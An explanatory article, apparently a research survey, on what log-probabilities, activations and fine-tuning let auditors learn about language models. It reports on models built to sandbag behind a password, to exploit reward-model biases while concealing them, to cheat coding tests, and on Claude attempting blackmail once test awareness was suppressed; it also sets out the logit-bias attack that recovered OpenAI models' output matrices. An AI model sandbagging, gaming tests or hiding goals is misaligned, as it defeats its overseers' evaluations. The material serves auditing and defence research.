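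"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" uses log-probabilities for most of its experiments. Its method measures how likely each prompt in a small set is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to the worst prompt in a much larger set. In 86 per cent of the misuse tests, forecasts for 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true value. Without log-probabilities, these probabilities would have to be estimated by sampling answers. If each of the 900 prompts had a probability of about 0.001, measuring them all to within 10 per cent would take 90 million answers. Eight of the ten researchers worked at Anthropic, and the models were versions of Claude.

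Output log-probabilities are enough to estimate a model's confidence in its own answer and to detect changes to the model. Scoring a fixed text, computing perplexity on a chosen document and most tests for whether a text was in the training data also need log-probabilities for the prompt, which OpenAI's chat interface does not return.

If the API lets a customer write the beginning of the model's answer, the customer can still work out the log-probability of a given text, one token at a time. They supply the first token and look for the second in the list of alternatives, then supply the first two and look for the third, and so on. A 500-token document takes about 500 requests, and if any token falls outside the top 20, the customer gets only an upper limit for the total. Researchers can also present fixed answers as options A to D and compare the probabilities of the letters. This measures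 something different, because a model may recognise a correct answer that it would almost never write.

### Rare harmful outputs

Testing only one answer per request can make a model look much safer than it is. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without any attempt to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the model was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. If the probability of failure were one in a million per request, a provider that handles a million requests a day would expect about one failure a day.

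Each of these tests took more than 3 million answers per model. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by steering its activations, collected answers from that version, and then corrected for the fact that it produces harmful answers too often:

estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of k sampled answers, p is its probability under the original model, q is its probability under the unsafe version, and h is 1 if a separate judge model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and p/q averages 0.00025 over those 400. The estimate is then 400 × 0.00025 / 1,000, or 0.0001.

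The method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. The comparison is weak for probabilities that low, because the benchmark was a count of harmful answers in 10,000 samples. At a probability of 0.0001, that count would average one and have a relative error of about 100 per cent, so agreement with it confirms the order of magnitude at most.

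Importance sampling uses p(xᵢ), the original model's probability for a text that another model wrote. This again requires log-probabilities for a supplied text, and the top 20 would often miss the tokens that make an answer unusual. Steering also needs access to activations, although the paper mentions prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to get an unsafe version.

Log-probabilities don't solve every problem with rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines how often a random input makes a certain token the model's top choice. The study used tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and needed about 4.3 billion runs of very small models to establish the true values. With a budget of 65,536 runs, plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero. The best methods in the study need white-box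 access because they use gradients to find inputs that favour the token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers the same range of probabilities and warns that treating uncorrelated activations as independent mostly leads to overestimates.

### Has the provider changed the model?

Providers can alter a model without changing its name, and may not notice a fault themselves. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

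Log-probabilities vary even when the model has not changed, which makes it harder to detect changes by comparing them over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and saw each token's log-probability fluctuate around an average. One cause is differences in hardware. Another is that a server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly changes the arithmetic. A single reported value is therefore noisy, and measuring a small effect requires averaging several.

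Their method, logprob tracking, collects ten one-token responses to the prompt "x" before a suspected change and ten after it. It averages each token's log-probability within each group, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two groups' averages. If two tokens average −1.20 and −2.50 before and −1.35 and −2.40 after, the result is (0.15 + 0.10)/2, or 0.125. The method then repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups and recalculates the difference. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

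Chauvin and colleagues compared three ways to detect changes to a model, using 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models, adding noise to their weights or removing weights. Tracking log-probabilities distinguished altered models from originals with an average AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on algebra questions and 0.670 for a statistical comparison of 50-token answers. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the 50-token answers.

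The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each being one model served by one provider) from ten providers for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record of the changes, so they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. Of the four providers they asked about earlier cases, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

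Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. This limitation led Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) to develop a method that uses only text, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for "border inputs", short prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost the same probability. At temperature 0, tiny variations in the arithmetic make the answer switch between the two. After even a slight change to the model, it usually returns the same token every time. To find border inputs, they send random short prompts three times each and keep those that get different answers.

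This method, called B3IT, had an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. Logprob tracking costs $0.14 a year, about a sixteenth as much, but that covers only one request an hour, so ten new responses take ten hours to collect. Ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. Doing without log-probabilities therefore costs very little here, provided that border inputs exist and the customer can set the temperature.

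Both conditions can fail. A survey of 131 endpoints found border inputs on 78 per cent. The method failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it generated. GPT-6 Astra also hides its reasoning and doesn't accept a custom temperature, so B3IT can't run on it as designed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes another text-only method, which sends the same fixed prompts to every endpoint and so doesn't have to search for new border inputs after each change.

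Text is also enough to detect a reseller that substitutes a different model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model five questions, 50 times each, with a short list of letters, numbers or colours to choose from. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the test compares the reseller's pattern of choices with that of the official API. The 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 in total, and the test detected most substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna. A different system prompt or setting can also change the choices, so a positive result does not prove that the reseller swapped the model.

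### What hidden reasoning does to the numbers

A reasoning model first samples a chain of thought and then an answer that depends on it. The probability of the answer is a sum over all the chains the model might have written:

P(answer) = Σ P(chain) × P(answer given that chain)

An API could report only the last factor, the probability of the answer given the chain it sampled. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.99 after 70 per cent of chains and with probability 0.02 after the other 30 per cent. The true probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70, but each call would show either 0.99 or 0.02.

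The customer could average the reported values over many calls, but this takes almost as many calls as counting the answers. Getting within 10 per cent of 0.70 takes 41 calls with log-probabilities and 44 without. Nearly all the variation comes from the chains, and log-probabilities remove only the small amount that remains once a chain is complete. If every chain gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, one call with log-probabilities would be enough.

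The same is true of rare outputs. If one chain in 1,000 almost always leads to a harmful answer and the rest never do, a researcher needs about 100,000 chains with or without log-probabilities.

Experiments suggest that real models often resemble the first case. In Kumaran's tests on reasoning models, log-probabilities no longer clearly outperformed stated confidence, which separated right from wrong answers better in four of seven comparisons. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planned comparison that ran into the same difficulty. Once a reasoning chain contains a phrase like "the answer should be: C", the probability of "C" as the final token mostly reflects the model repeating itself.

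The high number can still be correct. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem, judged before it starts thinking, from the chance that a particular answer is correct, judged afterwards. A customer deciding whether to trust one answer needs the later estimate, while a researcher studying how the model behaves across many users usually needs the earlier one. Agreement between samples is better for the researcher's purpose because every new sample includes a new chain of thought.

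The chain also contains useful log-probabilities. On mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found lower calibration error when using the probabilities of the whole generated text than when using those of the answer alone, though the difference was uncertain in some settings. Small differences added up over many tokens. Some of this signal may reflect length, since shorter chains are more often correct. A customer could get that part from a count of reasoning tokens.

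OpenAI requires reasoning to be turned off for the GPT-6 models that seem to offer log-probabilities. This gives clean numbers, but they describe only how the model answers without reasoning. A model that says "yes" with probability 0.60 when it answers at once may say it 95 per cent of the time after reasoning, so the results of a calibration study at effort "none" do not carry over to higher settings.

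Hidden reasoning interferes less with change detection in principle, because an altered model still produces altered probabilities. But the first visible token comes after a randomly sampled hidden chain of thought, which adds far more noise than the hardware does, so a test would need more samples. Scoring a supplied text is unaffected, since the model can compute those probabilities without writing a chain of thought.

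## What can activations show that outputs cannot?

A model that can't answer a question and a model that deliberately gets it wrong can write the same words. Their log-probabilities can match too, if someone has trained one to imitate the other. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at the activations or see how each model responds to further training.

Activations have revealed a deliberate failure that text-based tests missed, and shown that a model detected a test without mentioning it. They have also produced many false alarms, and in a comparison of tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, the best ones used only text.

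### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. Taylor, Black and colleagues built probes for deception in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study for the UK AI Security Institute. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest character, followed this instruction with a true or false statement, and recorded the activations. They then fitted weights that separated the honest cases from the dishonest ones.

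For an activation vector h, a typical probe computes

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. Suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and b is −1. The weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1, or 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. A real probe does the same with thousands of entries and gives a score for every token. Taylor and colleagues averaged the scores over each transcript and compared them with scores on ordinary conversations.

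To train a probe, a researcher needs an interface that returns the activations at a chosen layer for any text. At two bytes per number, one layer of gpt-oss-20b produces about 5.8 megabytes of activations for a 1,000-token transcript. Once the probe is trained, the provider could run it and return only the scores.

A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses it.

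### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for something the researcher already has examples of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Df + d

The matrix E turns h into a much longer list of numbers, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The result, f, says how strongly each feature is present. The matrix D then uses those strengths to build ĥ, an approximation of the original vector. A common training method minimises

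‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises using many features at once. After training, a vector might be roughly 3.1 times feature 12 plus 0.8 times feature 907, with every other feature at zero.

Features come without names, so a person or, more often, another language model reads the passages where a feature is strong and writes a description. The description is a guess about what those passages have in common, and it may not hold for other passages.

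If a suitable SAE already exists, the interface only has to return the feature strengths for each token. Training a new one requires activations from a very large amount of text. A billion tokens would produce about 5.8 terabytes of activations for one layer of gpt-oss-20b. Taylor and colleagues did not use SAEs during their experiment because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, they used SAEs that the company Goodfire had published for Llama 3.3 70B.

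### Steering

To find a vector for steering, a researcher often takes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honesty, and subtracts the average activation for one set from the average for the other. The system then adds this vector, v, at a chosen layer with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, calculated such vectors at layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B and added them at every token position.

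A related operation, ablation, removes a direction instead. If u is a vector of length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·u)u

leaves nothing of h in that direction. With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

If shifting a model's activations along a direction changes its behaviour, that direction has some causal influence on the behaviour, which a probe can't establish. But a large shift can also put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

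| Method | The interface must accept | The interface must return |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Texts and a choice of layer, or the weights of a finished probe | Activations, or one score per token |
| Sparse autoencoder | Texts, in very large amounts if the researcher trains the SAE | Activations, or feature strengths |
| Steering or ablation | A vector, a layer and a strength | The altered model's output |

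### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a model's answers. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Tests can therefore reveal a problem but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

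Casper and colleagues write that an auditor with access to a model's internals can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, study what the model represents, and fine-tune it to see whether dangerous abilities remain. Their example is an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. The model's text outputs can only provide examples of answers that do or don't seem to pander. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't treat the two differently.

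The auditor would learn more if the classifier failed than if it succeeded. A capable model probably represents a user's stated politics, because following the conversation requires it, so the classifier would probably succeed. The auditor would still not know whether the information affects the model's answers.

Activations also share the main weakness of outputs, since a probe run on 1,000 prompts shows only what happened on those prompts. Guaranteeing how a model behaves on all inputs would require understanding the computation itself, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this thoroughly for large models.

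*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. It argues that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk for the developer and measure how the system actually behaves. Casper and colleagues don't dispute the value of these tests. The disagreement is about how much an auditor gains from access beyond black-box, which experiments would have to settle.

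### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Taylor and colleagues studied it in a game. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could, and a blue team had to identify those two.

The red team built one of the sandbaggers, Cedar, from Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password. The red team trained it on the smaller model's full log-probabilities, so even Cedar's full log-probabilities might not have revealed the sandbagging. The other sandbagger, Oak, did badly only on a set of hacking tasks.

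In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. It judged one of the five models correctly. It recommended only Cedar for use, giving it a 25 per cent chance of sandbagging, and gave each of the three harmless models a chance of more than 90 per cent.

The probes had pointed to Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tests, both in absolute terms and compared with a harmless reference model. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores were lower when they supplied the password. The blue team had relied mainly on text because it didn't trust the probes enough, and it had some reason not to:

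- The red team had trained Oak and a harmless model, Baobab, to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. Both habits set off the probes.
- Another harmless model, Maple, looked suspicious because the blue team had compared it with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared with a broader set.
- Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password.
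- At noughts and crosses, Cedar tended to score higher for deception when it played correctly than when it blundered.

The rules also favoured the probes, because they barred the red team from training its models to evade methods that use activations.

SAEs also gave mixed results after the game. Both sandbaggers had prominent features with labels about errors, hedging or refusals. But on the same tests, the strongest feature in the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had refused nothing. An auditor who took this label literally would have wrongly accused the unmodified model.

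The most effective method used no activations. In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned the models on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its estimate for that model from 25 to 96 per cent. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, where it would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points. The team judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because Baobab also improved by 10 points on a science test.

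These results support Casper and colleagues' claim that questions and answers are not enough, and in particular their case for fine-tuning, which a provider can offer without revealing any activations.

### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set auditors a more open task than detecting sandbagging, because the auditors did not know what behavior to look for. They trained a model to believe that the reward models scoring its answers during training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

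Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Some had black-box access and others had white-box access, and three of the four found the objective. That count alone doesn't show how much activations contributed, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. Without the training not to confess, many models admitted everything. According to their blog post, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it confessed in about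 51 per cent of tests before this training and about 2 per cent after the stronger version.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it uses | Success rate |
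|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Text | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Text | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | Activations | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer. The helper model supplies many varied prompts for these tools, something the agent rarely did by itself.

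Tools that used activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, the success rate stayed at around 34 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

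SAE features helped the agent identify a model's hidden bias against AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two text tools.

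The activations sometimes contained a clue that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering did more harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

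The benchmark therefore measures how well one small agent uses each tool, and a more capable agent or a human expert might get more from the same activations. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. That could make every tool look better than it would on a real case.

Ordinary conversation has also worked well elsewhere. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an Anthropic agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of the 10 behaviours researchers had implanted in test models.

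The best text tools in AuditBench need more than a standard chat interface. Text completion and user sampling both require control over the formatting that marks whose turn it is, and prefilling requires permission to write part of the model's answer. A provider could greatly improve outside audits by allowing all three, without exposing any internal numbers.

### Turning activations into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different method from Marks and colleagues to read the model, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

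They first use gradients to measure how a small change in one layer's vector affects the last layer's vector, at the same token and at all later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for that layer. The lens then applies the output matrix W:

softmax(W norm(Jh))

where "norm" is the usual rescaling before the output. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly to a middle layer, as if every layer stored information in the same way. An interface could let researchers compute J themselves, which takes gradients, or it could return only the finished list of words.

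When the model with the hidden objective began to answer a question, "reward" or "bias" regularly appeared among the J-lens's top 25 words, even for "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when the J-lens was applied to a version of the model without the objective, or when the logit lens was applied to the model with it. But the researchers knew the objective and chose which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know the objective might have overlooked both words, because most of the list was ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

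A second test involved a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens on routine programming requests, but rarely did for a normal model. They already appeared after the model had been trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised any cheating, so they may reflect those documents as much as what the model was about to do.

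Gurnee and colleagues report that the basic lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, that its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and that it might entirely miss a well-practised bad habit.

### Does the model register that it is being tested?

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Some models write in their reasoning that they are being tested, but others may recognise a test without mentioning it.

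Anthropic has looked for internal representations of test awareness in its own models and reported the results in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on suppressing these representations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it behaved worse.

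Gurnee and colleagues later repeated the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5 with the J-lens. They removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". Across 180 runs in each condition, the removal reduced the share in which the model described the situation as a test from 71 to 3 per cent. The number of runs in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13.

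A researcher who saw only the text, with no blackmail in 180 runs, could have concluded that the blackmail rate was probably below 2 per cent. The intervention raised the rate to 7 per cent, which showed that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The model still refused in most runs and often gave ethical grounds, so recognising the test was not the only reason. Removing words such as "experiment" and "simulation" may also affect more than test awareness, so the 7 per cent is not an estimate of what the model would do in a real office.

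Findings on newer models are similar, though the published summaries give little detail about the methods:

- For Claude Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, gives about 29 per cent as the share of test transcripts in which activations suggested that the model was considering whether it was being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also mentions features related to concealment and strategic manipulation.
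- For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal while its activations indicated that it recognised them as transgressions.
- For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

The Sonnet 5 result doesn't establish that the model represents anything as a test. Tests differ from real conversations in length, subject and style, and those differences alone could explain why activations separate the two. Suppressing the relevant representations, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, is a better check. Outsiders can't repeat any of this work without access to Claude's activations.

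### Which questions need activations?

Researchers need activations to establish what information a model represents internally but leaves out of its answers. Asking the model does not work if it was trained not to mention the subject. A researcher with only text can make a test more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes, but this changes the prompt as well as the model's assessment of it. Steering and ablation change the activations while keeping the prompt the same, which makes the cause much easier to identify.

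Detecting sandbagging depends less on access to activations. If a model imitates a less capable one closely enough, testers can't tell from its outputs whether it is sandbagging, but they may be able to find out by fine-tuning it on a correct answer. A probe is still useful when they have no correct answer to train on.

Auditors can search for an unknown behaviour using text alone, but activations can shorten the search by suggesting a subject to ask about. AuditBench's results suggest that a provider that wants to help auditors find such behaviours would do better to offer prefilling and raw text before activations. Steering also reduces the effort needed to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers, as in Angell and colleagues' experiments.

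Auditors still need a model's outputs to measure how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. They can use a feature labeled "deception" to choose which conversations to read first, but they have to read them to find out whether the model deceived anyone.

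## What do log-probabilities reveal about a model and its hidden text?

A customer who can collect log-probabilities for a few thousand chosen tokens can work out a model's hidden dimension and most of the information in its output matrix, and can sometimes reconstruct a hidden prompt word for word. Until March 2024, two ordinary features of OpenAI's API were enough to do this, and the queries cost only a few dollars for the smallest models. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. Some OpenAI models still return 20 log-probabilities per token, but these reveal much less.

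### Counting dimensions

The logits are the output matrix W times the last hidden vector h. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens or more, but the few thousand entries of h determine every logit.

For example, suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3).

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
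|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| salty | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| thin | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| loud | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| cold | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 3 |

An outsider who sees only the logits could notice that the list for prompt 3 is twice the list for prompt 1 minus the list for prompt 2. For "loud", that gives 2 × 0 − 3 = −3. The list for any other prompt would also be a mixture of the first two, because every two-entry hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (2, 1), and multiplying by W keeps the proportions. The lists therefore span only two dimensions however many prompts the outsider tries, even though each list contains five numbers.

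Carlini and colleagues prove the general version. If Q holds the logit lists for n prompts side by side, and H holds the hidden vectors, then

Q = WH

The rank of Q, meaning the number of independent lists in it, can't exceed the hidden dimension. When the number of prompts exceeds the hidden dimension, the rank normally equals it.

Rounding makes the count harder, because a list that should be an exact mixture of the others will differ slightly from that mixture. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a set of lists and measures how far the lists extend along each one. The toy lists have singular values of 6.93, 5.20 and 0. With rounded logits, the third value would be tiny instead of zero, so the outsider looks for the point where the values drop sharply.

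Carlini and colleagues tested this method on six open models and estimated the hidden dimension to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of the true 768. When they inspected the model's activations at its usual precision, they found only 757 distinct directions, so the method had measured the number of dimensions the model was effectively using.

### The extra dimension in log-probabilities

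APIs return log-probabilities, which are the logits minus a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. In the toy model the constants are 3.52, 3.92 and 4.12. The log-probabilities for prompt 3 are −4.12, −1.12, −1.12, −7.12 and −1.12. Doubling the list for prompt 1 and subtracting the list for prompt 2 now gives −3.12, −0.12, −0.12, −6.12 and −0.12, each about 1 too high.

The three lists have singular values of 10.6, 5.1 and 0.3, so an outsider would count three dimensions. Two come from W, and the third is the direction in which all five values rise or fall together. Subtracting each list's average from its entries removes this third dimension and leaves two. Subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others also works.

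### Recovering the output matrix

The outsider can also learn most of W from the same lists. The logits for prompts 1 and 2 can serve as the two columns of a substitute matrix, whose rows are (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (0, 3) and (1, −1). This matrix gives the right logits for every prompt if the outsider rewrites the hidden vectors to match. For example, the vector for prompt 3 changes from (0, 3) to (2, −1).

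In general, for any invertible square matrix G,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

The outsider learns WG but not G, which mathematicians call recovering W up to a change of basis. WG preserves linear relations between the tokens' rows, so in both matrices the row for "thin" is the sum of the rows for "hot" and "salty". But multiplying by G can change the rows' lengths and the angles between them, so the outsider can't compare tokens by how close their rows are.

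For a model the size of gpt-oss-20b, G would have about 8.3 million unknown entries, compared with 579 million in W. The rescaling before the output matrix restricts G to rotations and reflections, but using this restriction takes far more computation. Carlini and colleagues also prove that, for ordinary transformers, outputs alone can't identify W exactly. They suggest that an attacker might narrow W down further if the provider stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, since few versions of the matrix would then fit.

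### How five log-probabilities became a full list

No commercial API returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned the five most likely tokens, but customers could use logit bias to choose which tokens those were.

Suppose an API returns two log-probabilities per position, and the outsider wants the logit of "loud" after prompt 1, where "thin" is the most likely token. With a bias of 5 on "loud", the API returns −0.20 for "loud" and −2.20 for "thin". Subtracting the second from the first cancels the softmax constant and gives 2.00. Removing the bias leaves −3.00, so the logit of "loud" is 3 below that of "thin", which matches the table (0 and 3).

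If the API returns five log-probabilities per query, one serves as the reference and the other four give new logits. Recovering the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden dimension takes far fewer queries per prompt, because an outsider needs the logits of only slightly more tokens than there are dimensions. The outsider also needs slightly more prompts than dimensions, so a hidden dimension of 1,024 takes at least 262,000 queries in total.

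Showing only the top token's log-probability would not have stopped this. If a customer lowers the logit of "loud" by 1, "thin" becomes slightly more likely, and the size of the increase reveals how likely "loud" was. Carlini and colleagues calculate that this works even if the API allows only biases of 0 and −1, though it gives only about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 for the reference-token method.

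### What the attack recovered

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to test five of its models and confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
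| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the whole matrix only for ada and babbage, for a total of $16. The typical error per weight was less than 0.001 after correcting for the unknown change of basis. Their often-quoted estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much. They withheld the two GPT-3.5 sizes at OpenAI's request and deleted the data.

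Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, reasoning that designers usually choose powers of two and that faulty outputs would inflate the count.

The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 on the hidden dimension much better than it supports a value of 4,096, because hidden dimensions are often not powers of two. For example, Babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536 and gpt-oss-20b has one of 2,880. The suggestion that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token is even weaker, because it assumes both a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a typical number of layers.

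Neither team recovered any other layer. The method works only if the last step is a plain matrix multiplication, and Carlini and colleagues write in a blog post that a single non-linear step would break it. Every earlier layer contains such steps. In gpt-oss-20b, the output matrix holds about 3 per cent of the weights, which can't run the model on their own. The paper finds no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and leaves open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation, which copies a model's behaviour without its weights.

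### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues thought of the method in 2020 but didn't realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. After a 90-day wait, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic was never vulnerable because it didn't offer logit bias.

OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. A customer could still push "loud" into the answer, but the list of alternatives would show the model's original probabilities. Users noticed almost at once, and the change came up in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* A customer there wanted to ban certain tokens and sample from the rest. Another user replied that a bias no longer removed tokens from the list as of 4 March, and that the list could now contain 20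 tokens instead of five.

OpenAI had restricted a similar combination in 2023. Customers could previously get the log-probability of every prompt token by requesting log-probabilities together with `echo`, a setting that repeated the prompt in the response. Removing that option made extraction more expensive and took away the easiest way to score text that the model had not written.

The 2024 change slowed extraction but did not prevent it. A customer can still infer logits from text alone by adjusting the bias until the answer changes. The best version of this search takes 3.7 queries per logit, up from a quarter of a query before the change. Finlayson and colleagues point out that each prompt needs fewer queries after the first few thousand prompts. Once someone knows the space of possible outputs, a few thousand logits determine the rest of the list, just as the logits of "hot" and "salty"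 determine the other three in the toy model. One customer could run those first few thousand prompts and publish the result for everyone else.

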